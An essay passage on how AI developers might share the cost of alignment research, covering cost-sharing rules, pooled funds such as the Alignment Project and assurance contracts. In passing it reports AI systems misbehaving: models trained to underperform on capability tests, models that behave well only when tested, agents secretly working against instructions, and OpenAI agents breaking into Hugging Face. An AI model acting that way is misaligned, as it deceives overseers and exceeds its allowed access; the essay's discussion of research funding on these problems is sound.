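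An honest company might also report $240m. If B sold mostly image tools, the research might be worth only that much to it, and a revenue-based bill of $300m would be a good reason to stay out. An outsider can't easily tell whether B's figure is honest.

Some ways of charging developers remove the reason to lie about their benefits. In a scheme that the economist Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, each party pays only the part of the cost that the others' declared benefits don't cover. B, C and D declare $640m between them, so A pays $360m. Each of the other three pays nothing, because the other developers' declared benefits exceed $1bn. A developer can't reduce its bill by understating its benefit unless doing so stops the programme. But the scheme raises only $360m, so a government or donor would have to find the other $640m. It is also open to collusion, since B could exaggerate its benefit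 until A owed nothing, and B would still pay nothing itself.

### Payment by contribution to the cost

An airport needs a long runway for its largest aircraft, but small planes need only a short one. In 1973, Stephen Littlechild and Guillermo Owen showed that the Shapley value, a general rule for dividing joint costs, has a simple form in this case. It divides the cost of each stretch of runway equally among the aircraft that need it, so small planes are charged a share of the beginning of the runway but nothing for the end, which only the largest need.

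Alignment research could have a similar structure if more capable models need all the research that simpler models need, plus more. Suppose D needs research costing $100m, C $300m, B $700m and A the full $1bn. The cost then divides into four layers.

| Layer of research | Cost | Needed by | Each pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $100m | $100m | A, B, C and D | $25m |
| $100m to $300m | $200m | A, B and C | $66.7m |
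| $300m to $700m | $400m | A and B | $200m |
| $700m to $1bn | $300m | A | $300m |

Adding up the layers gives about $592m for A, $292m for B, $92m for C and $25m for D.

The general rule, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, explains why an equal split within each layer is fair. Imagine that the developers join the programme one at a time, and that each pays whatever its arrival adds to the total cost. An early arrival pays a lot and a late one may pay nothing, so the rule takes the average over every possible order:

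payment = average cost that the developer adds, over all orders of joining

Four developers can join in 24 orders. D joins first in a quarter of them and adds $100m to the bill. Otherwise it adds nothing, because whoever joined before it already needed that research. Its average is $25m. C also joins first in a quarter of the orders, and then adds $300m. In another twelfth, it joins after D but before A and B, and adds $200m. Its average is $75m plus $16.7m, or about $92m. The same rule applies to the $100m accident at the bank. The damage occurs only when both causes are present, so whichever company comes second adds the full $100m. Each company comes second in half the orders, so each owes $50m.

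Under the Shapley value, developers don't pay for research they have no use for. Under equal shares, A pays $250m although $300m of the programme serves A alone, so the others pay at least $50m for research only A needs. But the Shapley value doesn't depend on how much the research is worth to those who need it. D would pay $25m for a gain of $16m, so it wouldn't join voluntarily. If D stayed out, the other three could split its $25m and still gain. They would do better to let D join for $16m, or slightly less, and pay about $3m each to cover the rest of its share.

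Developers can also manipulate the rule by claiming to need less research than they do. B might say that $300m of research is enough and then read the rest when it is published. Merging can save developers a little money too. C and D owe about $117m in total as separate companies but would owe only $100m as one.

Side by side, the payments look like this. The row for risk uses the invented percentages above.

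| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Value of the programme to each* | *$960m* | *$480m* | *$144m* | *$16m* |
| Equal shares | $250m | $250m | $250m | $250m |
| Ability to pay (revenue) | $600m | $300m | $90m | $10m |
| Risk created | $400m | $200m | $100m | $300m |
| Benefit received | $600m | $300m | $90m | $10m |
| Contribution to cost | $592m | $292m | $92m | $25m |

A would pay least under equal shares, B under the charge for risk, and C and D under division by revenue or benefit. Each developer is likely to think the rule that is cheapest for it is also the fairest. At least with these numbers, choosing between revenue and contribution to cost makes little difference to A, B and C, so they have little reason to delay an agreement over it.

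### What to measure

Any rule except equal shares needs a measurement, and a developer can lower its bill by changing whatever the administrator measures.

Revenue is the easiest figure to check because auditors already check it, but deciding which revenue counts is harder. A search company that puts AI answers above its results still earns its money from advertising, and it will say that little of this is AI revenue. A developer can lower its reported revenue by selling cheaply to a sister company that charges the customers, or by taking computing time from a partner instead of cash. A share based on revenue also leaves out models that aren't on sale, such as the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face while still in testing.

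The amount of computing used to train a model is a closer measure of what the model can do, and a developer has to commit it before release. But a company can get more ability from less training by training a small model on a large one's answers, or by letting a model compute for longer when it answers a question. It can also divide the training between legally separate companies. A charge on all training would also apply to alignment training, so careful developers would pay more. Exempting alignment training would solve that problem but give every developer a reason to describe ordinary product work as alignment.

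Charging developers according to their models' capabilities requires testing the models. This seems to fit the risk better than charging by the size of the training run, since a large run can produce a mediocre model. But a developer can hold back its best model or train a model to do badly on the tests that determine the bill. Some capabilities are also worth encouraging. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help both attackers and defenders, and a test score doesn't separate the two uses.

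Incidents may be the worst basis for a regular charge, even though they are the most direct evidence that a company has caused harm. Too few companies report them already, and a charge for each report would make it more profitable to hide them. The developer that searched its own records most thoroughly would get the largest bill. An administrator could reduce the charge for incidents that a company reports itself and add a penalty for those it hides. Even then, a short record of small accidents would be little help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

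Basing the bill on a mix of measures, such as half on revenue and half on training compute, leaves less to gain from manipulating either one. It also makes the bill harder to predict and easier to dispute. Despite its faults, revenue seems the best starting point for dividing the cost of shared research, mainly because outsiders can verify it.

Developers will also want credit for research they already publish. If B has spent $100m on methods that anyone can use, it can fairly ask to deduct that from its $300m. But somebody has to judge whether the work was useful to other developers, and whether B would have done it anyway to improve its products.

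### Small companies, open models and latecomers

D provides only 1% of the money under the revenue rule, so excusing it costs the others little. How the exemption works matters more. If companies with revenue below $10bn pay nothing, C owes nothing on its $9bn, but it will owe $100m as soon as its revenue reaches $10bn. A company in C's position might split in two or delay a sale to stay under the limit. Exempting the first $5bn of each company's revenue avoids this jump. A would then pay about $655m, B $298m and C $48m, and C's bill would rise gradually as it grew.

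An exemption from research costs shouldn't automatically extend to safety duties. Losing D's $10m makes the research programme slightly smaller or slightly more expensive for the others, but if D skips the release test, an attacker can use D's model and nobody is protected.

Open-weight developers publish the trained parameters of their models, so anyone can download, run and modify them. Such a developer may earn almost nothing from a model that millions of people use, while cloud companies earn money by running it for customers. A charge based on revenue would then miss the developer and fall on the cloud companies, if the rule covered them. A charge based on risk would make the developer pay for uses that it can't see or stop. The developer arguably accepted this when it published the model, but it also gave other people something valuable, including outside researchers who need access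 to a model's parameters for alignment work. For research costs, it seems reasonable to charge the companies that sell access to the model, because they have the income and an interest in reliable models. That doesn't settle who should pay if someone downloads the model and removes its safeguards.

Suppose a fifth company, E, enters the market after the $1bn programme has finished. It is the same size as C and needs the same research. If E can use the published results without paying, other companies will have a reason to arrive late. The airport rule gives a natural entry fee. With five companies, each pays $20m for the first layer, and the four that need the second layer pay $50m each for it, so E owes $70m. The money would go back to the founders, with about $21.7m each for A, B and C, and $5m for D.

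But the research costs no more when E uses it too. If the fee keeps E out of the market, customers have one fewer company to choose from and nobody saves any money. The founders might set the fee high to keep E out, which is close to what the FTC's chair suspects of the companies that ask for regulation. Charging E only after its revenue reaches a certain level would reduce this risk.

### Who bears the charge in the end

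The company that pays the bill doesn't necessarily bear the cost, because it may recover the money by raising prices.

A fixed bill is hard to pass on. If A owes $600m however much it sells, the price that earns it the most profit is the same as before, so its shareholders bear the charge. A charge of 1% of revenue is different because each sale adds to it. In a simple competitive market, the customers' part of such a charge is:

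customers' part = s / (s + d)

Here s is the percentage by which companies would increase their output if the price rose by 1%, and d is the percentage by which customers would reduce their purchases. If s is 2 and d is 1, customers bear two thirds of the $1bn, or about $667m, and shareholders bear the rest. A $20 monthly subscription would rise by about 13 cents. With only four sellers, the actual increase could be higher or lower, but even if they passed on the full $1bn, the subscription would rise by only 20 cents.

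If four companies share the cost and a fifth pays nothing but sells a similar model, the four can't raise their prices without losing customers, so their shareholders bear more of the cost. A developer could also take the money from its own safety team's budget, in which case the shared programme would replace alignment work instead of adding to it.

Customers live all over the world, while few countries have a frontier developer. If half of the four companies' sales are abroad, foreign customers pay about $333m of the $667m. This may be fair, since they also benefit from safer models and would otherwise contribute nothing. But they have no vote on which research the money supports, and a clinic in a poor country faces the same price rise as a bank in a rich one. Governments negotiating national shares would have to consider what their citizens already pay through higher prices.

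### What companies and governments have said about fair shares

Public statements on the subject are much vaguer than these formulas. The most prominent recent example is the Dumfries House principles, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of international affairs, published on 4 December 2026. King Charles III had met AI leaders in September at Dumfries House, his Scottish estate. The foundation then developed the text in confidential talks with participants, according to *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (Constantin, 2026). Contributors came from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and charities.

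One of the ten principles is that the benefits and burdens of AI should be shared fairly. This covers much more than alignment, because the burdens include AI's use of energy, water and land (Faisal, 2026, *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*). Another passage, which The National quoted, is more specific: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Deployers are the companies that put a model to use, such as the bank in the accident above.

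Holding developers liable for harm comes closest to making those who create the risk pay, and it would move some responsibility back towards developers. In 2024, the British government acknowledged that the law often places liability on the last company in the chain, usually the one using the technology, according to Data Protection Report's *UK government's response to AI White Paper consultation* (2024). The developers best able to prevent a harm may then have little incentive to do so. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps and the difficulty of assigning responsibility across the companies involved with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament.

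The quoted sentence doesn't specify whether responsibility should be proportionate to each company's control over the model, its earnings from it, or its part in causing the harm. The word "foreseeable" also excludes accidents that nobody expected, which are part of the reason for doing alignment research. Another passage, which Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) relayed from the Guardian, would hold accountable anyone who develops dangerous capabilities without safeguards. That also puts the burden on whoever creates the risk, but it deals with blame for particular conduct, not the cost of research that everyone needs.

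The foundation said that investment in safety would need to increase as the technology advances, according to Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI*. Under the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which a legislative resolution on LegiScan reproduces, investment in AI should likewise come with funding for research on its beneficial use. Taken literally, this principle suggests charging developers according to what they invest. Unlike a charge on revenue, this would cover a company that has raised billions but has nothing to sell yet.

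Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said at the launch that safety and security research needed "an order of magnitude more resources and talent", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026). He did not say in that remark who should pay. A programme ten times as large would cost the four developers $10bn, or 10% of their revenue, and disagreements over their shares would involve ten times as much money.

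The Dumfries House principles don't require anyone to pay. They are voluntary and carry no penalties, and no organisation checks whether companies follow them, according to Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026). The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes them as values and limits for judging future choices rather than a system of regulation. A and D could both endorse fair sharing, even if A proposed equal payments of $250m and D offered only $10m.

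## Pooled research funds

A pooled research fund collects money from several contributors, and one administrator grants it to researchers. This spares each contributor from having to find and judge projects, but it doesn't remove the temptation to free ride. In the four-developer example, B gets back 48 cents on each dollar whether it spends the dollar on its own published research or pays it into a fund. A voluntary fund therefore needs contributors with some other reason to give, such as a government's duty to the public or a company's wish to look responsible.

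### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, launched a fund called the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025. It grew from over £15m at launch to £27m by February 2026, when the institute announced the first grants in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The early backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Britain and Canada. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several smaller funders had joined by February. OpenAI contributed £5.6m ($7.5m), nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total.

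Backers don't all have to give cash, since at the launch the UK government also invited contributions of cloud computing and venture capital for start-ups. It is therefore hard to tell from the list of backers how much each company gave.

The institute sets the research agenda, with guidance from outside advisers. *Our priority research areas* gives two goals: to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and to design systems that don't try. The institute lists questions under these goals for different disciplines, roughly in order from the most theoretical to the most experimental. Researchers can also propose something that isn't on the list.

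Universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams anywhere in the world could apply. The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes a two-stage selection. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, which the institute judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to write a full application with a research sponsor, an expert who helped with the plan and budget. A panel that excluded the sponsors assessed the full applications. Of more than 800 initial applications, 101 reached the second stage and 60 won grants.

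Each funder in the Alignment Project could score applications by its own criteria, and funders other than the British government could issue their own contracts. The arrangement is therefore partly a shared selection process rather than a single fund. This makes it easier for organisations with different rules to join, but also gives each some say over which projects its money supports.

The fund pays all of a project's eligible costs, normally between £50,000 and £1m, according to *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*. If the whole £27m went to the 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee reports on agreed milestones. This protects the funders, but a small team without savings may struggle to pay the first month's salaries, so the institute considers paying in advance in exceptional cases.

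Some grantees also receive computing and advice. DIGIT reported at the launch that up to £5m in cloud computing credits would be available. The fund can also offer API credits, which pay for requests sent to a company's model over the internet. These let a researcher study the model's responses but don't normally give access to its parameters or training data.

The *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) Grant Funding Agreement*, the standard contract for government-funded projects, lets grantees keep the rights to what they produce but gives the government a free, permanent, worldwide licence to use the material in support of other projects. The government can also publish the material and pass the licence on. A grantee therefore can't stop the government from sharing a useful method, although rival developers benefit only once somebody shares it. Other funders' contracts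 may have different terms.

The 60 projects are in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Some are far from producing anything a developer could sell. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember and what it should deliberately forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it will produce. LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

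Another grant pays for five full-time researchers at the ELLIS Institute (2026), a research centre in Tübingen, to spend two years studying test awareness, a model's ability to detect when someone is testing it. A model with this ability could behave well only during tests, so every developer that relies on safety tests has an interest in the research, and none has to pay for it alone.

The ELLIS team has two years of funding from early 2026 and will still be at work in 2028, so it is too soon to judge the fund by its projects' results. The institute requires a final evaluation from every grantee, which should eventually make the fund easier to judge.

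The fund's future is uncertain. In February 2026, the government and the institute promised a second round for the summer. By mid-August, the round had not opened, and the institute said on the fund's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. *The Alignment Project* gives no reason, but it states that the first round awarded over £27m, which would leave little for a second without new contributions. The institute expects to run other academic grant programmes.

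### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in 2023 to work together on the safety of the most advanced models. Amazon and Meta joined later. Members fund the Forum through fees and supply its board, as *Our mission* explains. The Forum writes guidance on safety practices and runs an agreement under which members exchange information about threats. The cost is small for companies of their size. The Forum's operating revenue was $3m in the 2025 financial year, or $500,000 per member on average, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025).

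The Forum's founders also set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023, with support from three foundations and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund had about $12m. It gave $4m to 12 recipients in its first round and $5.2m to 11 in its second, which leaves at most $2.8m before running costs.

The fund's second round was slow. It asked for proposals in late 2024 and received over 100, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* came only in December 2025. In June 2025, the Meridian Institute, which had administered the fund independently of the companies, announced that it was closing. The Forum, whose board represents the contributors, took over and now manages the grants.

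Much of the fund's work concerns misuse rather than alignment. One grantee, SecureBio, wrote a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Another wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether models can assist with bacterial weapons. Apollo Research received a grant for work closer to alignment, building monitors that catch AI agents secretly working against their instructions.

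The biological projects also show that funders can't always let everyone use the results. SecureBio's questions are available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. The bacterial prompts were still under review to determine whether releasing them could help an attacker. Such research can serve all developers without being public, but somebody has to decide who gets it, and a developer outside the group may lack a test that would make its model safer.

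| | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2025 | October 2023 |
| Size | over £27m (about $36m) | about $12m |
| Administrator | UK AI Security Institute | Meridian Institute, then Frontier Model Forum |
| Grants | 60 in one round | 23 in two rounds |
| Average grant | about £450,000 ($600,000) | about $400,000 |
| State in August 2026 | closed to applications, with no similar programme likely in 2026 | remaining money reserved for narrow, urgent projects |

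(The dollar figures for the Alignment Project use the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's grant.)

Neither fund had a large new round open in August. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* mentions only the use of the remaining money.

### Grants from single companies and donors

A company can also run a grant programme by itself. In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10m for outside research on aligning AI systems more capable than people, in grants of $100,000 to $2m. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models, to people studying the safety of open-weight models. Credits are quick to hand out and give researchers something they need, but they can't pay salaries. They also bring new users to the company's product.

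The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than any of these programmes, but much of its giving goes to other causes. In October 2026, it announced $50m for 163 American community groups, including arts organisations and local newsrooms (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). That round is larger than the whole Alignment Project, and none of it is for alignment research.

Coefficient Giving, the largest donor in the field, shows how much one funder can do without a pool. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), it gave $36m to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be misaligned. That is about as much as the Alignment Project divided among 60 projects. OpenAI later brought in Redwood and one other outside group to investigate after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An organisation with that much money can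 keep experienced staff available for unplanned investigations, which is hard to do on a grant for one project.

Technical alignment has been a small part of what Coefficient Giving supports. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put the donor's 2024 grants for technical alignment and oversight at around $12m. (The donor, then called Open Philanthropy, is also Transformer's main funder.) The $400m attributed to Coefficient Giving for 2025 covers a much broader field. By Transformer's count, the UK project's original £15m (about $20m) was more than the largest philanthropic funder had spent on technical alignment in the previous year.

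### Which developers pay

The lists of backers give a rough measure of free riding among the large American developers.

| Developer | Alignment Project | AI Safety Fund | Amount in the official announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | yes | £5.6m to the Alignment Project |
| Anthropic | yes | yes | not stated |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | not stated |
| Amazon | yes, through Amazon Web Services | not listed | not stated |
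| Google | not listed | yes | not stated |
| Meta | not listed | not listed | none |
| xAI | not listed | not listed | none |

No Chinese developer appears on either list. But the table shows only who pays into these two funds, and a company that isn't listed may still contribute to alignment research in other ways. Google DeepMind, for example, publishes its own research, and one of its researchers advises the Alignment Project.

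Only OpenAI's contribution can be compared with revenue. Its $7.5m was about 0.06% of its 2025 revenue of $13.1bn, according to the leaked but audited accounts, or five hours of revenue at that year's average rate. Anthropic took in about the same amount every hour in the third quarter of 2026, according to unaudited figures.

If OpenAI and Anthropic had each paid 1% of their 2025 revenue, as the four imaginary developers do under the revenue rule, they would have contributed $177m together, nearly five times the size of the Alignment Project. Funding the entire project would have cost the two companies only about 0.2% of their combined revenue that year. Most of the project's money came from others.

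These sums are so small that the developers could clearly afford more, and voluntary pools have so far moved very little of the cost of alignment work onto the companies with the most revenue. Outside research may not be the best use of additional money, however, since a developer may achieve more with its own staff and models.

### Reputation and displaced spending

One criticism of these funds is that they let a company buy a good reputation cheaply. Suppose appearing on a fund's list of backers is worth $5m to B. If any contribution is enough, B can get that benefit by giving $100,000. If the fund instead requires at least $9m, B loses 52 cents on each dollar it gives, or about $4.7m. That is less than the listing is worth, so B joins and the fund receives 90 times as much. At a minimum of $10m, B would lose $5.2m and stay away.

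A pooled fund can make use of a company's desire for good publicity by setting a minimum contribution or publishing how much each backer gives. Money given for publicity still pays for research, but it does harm if legislators treat it as a reason not to impose duties that would cost the company far more.

It is hard to tell whether pooled funds add to alignment research, because a developer might pay into one and cut its own safety budget by the same amount. In the government's announcement, OpenAI's Mia Glaese said the grant complements the company's internal alignment work. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI doesn't publish what it spends on that work. OpenAI dissolved the team behind its 2023 grants in May 2024, but this doesn't show that grants replaced internal work. Outside grantees could not fully replace any lost internal work that needed access to unreleased models.

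Money from governments and donors can have the same effect. In the version of the four-developer example where each further dollar of research is worth less than the last, A would pay for the first $479m by itself. If a government puts $100m into the same programme, A still has no reason to take the total beyond $479m, so it cuts its own payment to $379m. The programme is no larger than before, and taxpayers have saved A $100m, an effect economists call crowding out.

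Crowding out is likely to be less complete in practice. A company that gives partly for its reputation wants its name on the contribution, so a government's payment is not a full substitute. Governments can also choose projects that no developer would have paid for, such as early theoretical work. According to *Grants*, the institute's Challenge Fund, a separate programme with grants of up to £200,000, asks applicants for research that would not happen without its money. Applicants have a reason to claim that their projects qualify, but the rule at least makes reviewers consider whether they do.

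### Influence over the research

Companies that pay for safety research may prefer projects that don't embarrass them. When OpenAI joined the Alignment Project, it said its money would not influence which projects were selected, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. OpenAI gave the grant through Renaissance Philanthropy, the non-profit that administers it, and said the money would pay for more of the projects that the institute had already vetted.

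The pool offers some protection against a single company's influence. A government body wrote the agenda, and OpenAI provided only about a fifth of the funding, so a project that one company disliked could find another backer. But each funder may score applications by its own criteria, so it could still influence which projects get funded without changing the agenda. Researchers may also avoid topics they think a future funder would dislike, and no selection rule can prevent that.

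Bengio advises the Alignment Project, and the non-profit he founded received one of its grants. Nothing suggests that he took part in that decision, and a small field would lose many of its best advisers if their organisations could never apply. But the published procedure, which keeps research sponsors off the final panel, has no similar rule for advisers, and one would be easy to add.

A contract can protect the findings once the research has begun. In November 2026, OpenAI promised $2m to a research network on AI and child safety. The teams will keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*. Alignment funds could require the same terms in every grant that uses company money. These terms protect only the projects that win funding, so independent judges still need to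 choose the projects.

### Donors with AI shares

Philanthropic funding does not depend on AI companies' budgets, but it can depend on their share prices. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40bn a year to American philanthropy. His projection depended on Anthropic and OpenAI going public, which Anthropic has since done. The $40bn would go to causes of every kind, but if only 5% reached AI safety, the field would receive $2bn a year, more than all the donors expected to give to it in 2026.

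Stan warns that this would tie independent scrutiny of AI companies to their valuations. If AI shares fell by half, donors who still held them could give much less, perhaps just when the companies were cutting their own safety teams to save money. The donors would also have a conflict of interest, because research that led a government to delay a new model could reduce the value of their shares. They can avoid both problems by selling shares early and putting the proceeds in a fund that invests outside AI. But those who expect AI shares to keep rising have a financial reason to wait, which keeps the charity dependent on the industry for longer.

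Anthropic's own plans are on a similar scale. In October 2026, it said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. At the company's valuation of close to $1tn earlier in the year, the stake would be worth almost $50bn. But the fund would be part of the company, and Anthropic had yet to explain who would govern it. Its example of the fund's work was AI's effect on jobs, not alignment. Phil Buchanan, head of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said he would wait for evidence before getting excited.

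Much larger donations would also be difficult to spend well. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, an essay on the closure of a philanthropic fund that made many small grants, argues that the main obstacle to giving away billions effectively is a shortage of people who can spot important ideas that others have missed, rather than a shortage of hours to evaluate applications. Full-time grantmakers have little contact with the technical work that develops this skill. If that is right, funds may need to pay for researchers' training and for new organisations before they can use much more money on projects.

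### Research without access to the best models

Even a generous grant leaves an outside researcher with far less computing power and access to models than a developer's own staff. Grants from the Alignment Project usually have a maximum of £1m (about $1.3m). Anthropic spends that much per employee in about seven months on computing for training, research and internal use. Outsiders also can't study a model until the company gives them access, and some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that were still in testing. OpenAI says frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on advanced models and large amounts of computing.

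Some alignment research doesn't need this access. A proof about when one AI system can reliably check another requires a mathematician's time, and researchers can run many experiments on open-weight models. This is probably one reason the Alignment Project emphasizes theory. But a technique that works on a small open model may fail on a much more capable one, so someone with access to the more capable model has to test it there.

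Developers could contribute that access along with their money. Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that a company can choose to open its records to outsiders. Each contributor could agree to test the most promising methods on its own latest models and report whether they worked, without handing over the parameters. The staff time and computing might cost a company more than its present donations, and the reports could reveal weaknesses to competitors. But the arrangement would give researchers access that foundations can't buy for them.

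## Commitments that depend on others joining

The Alignment Project and the AI Safety Fund took whatever each backer chose to give. A developer could instead promise to pay, or to slow down, only if its rivals make the same promise. The developer then doesn't risk acting alone, but it may still be tempted to let the others pay.

### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds only if enough others make the same pledge. Alexander Tabarrok's *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998) explains it with a town that needs a dike six feet high to hold back a flood, where a lower dike would be useless. People may stay home because they expect too few others to come, which would waste their work, or because they expect enough to come without them. The mayor can prevent wasted work by promising to start only when enough workers have gathered.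 If he starts only when everyone has agreed to help, nobody can free ride either, because a single refusal cancels the dike.

Suppose the four developers sign pledges of $600m, $300m, $90m and $10m for the $1bn research programme, and the pledges take effect only if all four sign. Without this agreement, A could withhold its $600m and still gain $384m from the research the others paid for. Under the agreement, A's refusal would end the programme and A would gain nothing, so it does better to sign and gain $360m. The same reasoning applies to the other three.

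But the contract can still fail. If A expects B to refuse, A gains nothing by signing, and even a small cost such as legal fees is a reason not to sign. B may refuse because it expects A to refuse. The programme then doesn't happen, although all four wanted it.

### Paying the signers when a contract fails

Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays everyone who signed if too few others do. Suppose this payment is $5m.

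| | Pledge | Net gain if it signs and so do all the others | Net gain if it signs and another refuses | Net gain if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600m | $360m | $5m | 0 |
| B | $300m | $180m | $5m | 0 |
| C | $90m | $54m | $5m | 0 |
| D | $10m | $6m | $5m | 0 |

Signing is now a dominant strategy, meaning that each developer does better by signing, whatever it expects the others to do. Even a developer that expects the contract to fail has a reason to sign, because it would then collect the $5m. If all four developers reason this way, they all sign and the organiser pays nothing. The organiser can lose at most $15m, if three sign and one refuses.

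The organiser could be a government or a foundation. Tabarrok had in mind a profit-seeking entrepreneur, who would charge each signer slightly less than the good is worth to it and keep what was left after paying for the work. The profit in the example could be almost $600m, although competing organisers would push the price down towards the cost. The payment for failure has to be small compared with the gains from success. If it were $250m per signer, the companies could agree that one of them would refuse and then split $750m, which is more than the $600m they gain from the programme.

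The organiser also needs to know roughly what the good is worth to each party. If B sells mostly image tools and the research is worth only $240m to it, it would lose $60m on a $300m pledge, so it refuses and the organiser owes the others $15m. In one of Tabarrok's examples, each person's valuation is equally likely to be anything from zero to a maximum, and the most profitable contract for a large group succeeds only half the time. A later essay, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, gives this uncertainty as the main reason such contracts probably can't raise a lot of money. An organiser can study four companies more closely than thousands of strangers, but must still rely partly on what the companies choose to reveal.

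The payments, also known as refund bonuses, have done well in laboratory tests. Cason and Zubrickas found in 2017 that they led groups to provide more public goods, according to Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017). Tabarrok has since run experiments with both of them and reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the bonuses work. Tabarrok invented the mechanism, so replications by economists with no stake in it would be useful. Researchers have also run a pilot outside the laboratory to raise money from individuals for farmers who change how they manage their land. A company's board considering a pledge of several hundred million dollars might respond quite differently from the individuals in these studies.

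### Would the others really cancel?

Suppose B refuses to sign. Under the contract, the programme does not go ahead, but the research is still worth $1,120m to A, C and D, which is $120m more than it costs. They could write a new contract in which A pays about $857m, C $129m and D $14m, and all three would still gain. B would then gain $480m without paying anything, compared with a net gain of $180m if it had signed, so it has a good reason to refuse if it expects this to happen.

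The threat to cancel is not believable against the smaller companies either, because the research would still be worth more than its $1bn cost to the remaining three: $1,456m without C, or $1,584m without D. Only A is pivotal, because the research is worth just $640m to B, C and D together and they would not pay $1bn for it. A therefore knows that its refusal would end the programme.

But B and C can't both free-ride, because if both refuse to sign, the research is worth only $976m to A and D, and the programme fails. Each therefore wants the other to sign, and the programme could stall while they wait.

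The contract could fine any signer that joins a replacement programme within, say, two years. But once B had refused, all the signers would want the organiser to waive the fine, and a government would have little reason to insist on it. In the earlier example the public gains $3 from each dollar of research, so cancelling the programme to punish one company would cost the public $3bn.

Another option is to share the results only with those who pay. Signing is then the best choice even if the contract doesn't require every signature, as Tabarrok shows for a bridge that only signers may cross. This could work for research that mainly improves products. It is a bad option for methods that prevent accidents, because if B didn't pay, its models would run without those methods and the public would be exposed to the consequences.

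### Matching and quadratic funding

Under a matching scheme, one party promises to add a fixed amount to every dollar that another pays. Suppose A promises $2 for each dollar from B. B's dollar then buys $3 of research, which is worth $1.44 to B, so B pays. A spends $2 and receives $2.88 in benefits. To fund the whole programme, B pays about $333m and gains about $147m after its payment, while A pays about $667m and gains about $293m. Nobody has to threaten to cancel the programme, although C and D still pay nothing. The promise must be binding, because once B has paid, A loses 4 cents on every dollar it adds.

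A government can also partly match A's spending. If it adds 5 cents to each dollar A spends, that dollar buys research worth slightly more than $1 to A, which is enough to make A pay. The $1bn programme would then cost A about $952m and taxpayers about $48m. The match rewards A for paying more, whereas A could respond to an unconditional grant by paying less.

Quadratic funding, which Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed in 2018, gives the largest match to projects with many backers. A sponsor tops up each project until it has

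total funding = (sum of the square roots of all contributions)²

If the four developers give $1m each, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)² = $16m, of which the sponsor pays $12m. If A alone gives $4m, the project gets $4m and the sponsor adds nothing. The idea is that a project with four backers probably benefits more people than a project with one.

But A can secretly give the other three $1m each to donate to its favourite project. A has still spent $4m, and the project now gets $16m. If A instead donated $400,000 through each of ten subsidiaries, the project would get $40m. Thousands of small donors would be hard to organise in this way, but four large companies could do it quickly, so quadratic funding is a poor fit for frontier developers.

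### The Windfall Clause

A Windfall Clause is a developer's promise to give away a large share of its profits if AI ever makes it extraordinarily rich. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly to spread the gains from AI more fairly. Making the promise costs a company little because such profits are unlikely, but it also raises no money for alignment research in the meantime. It might still make companies less tempted to skimp on safety.

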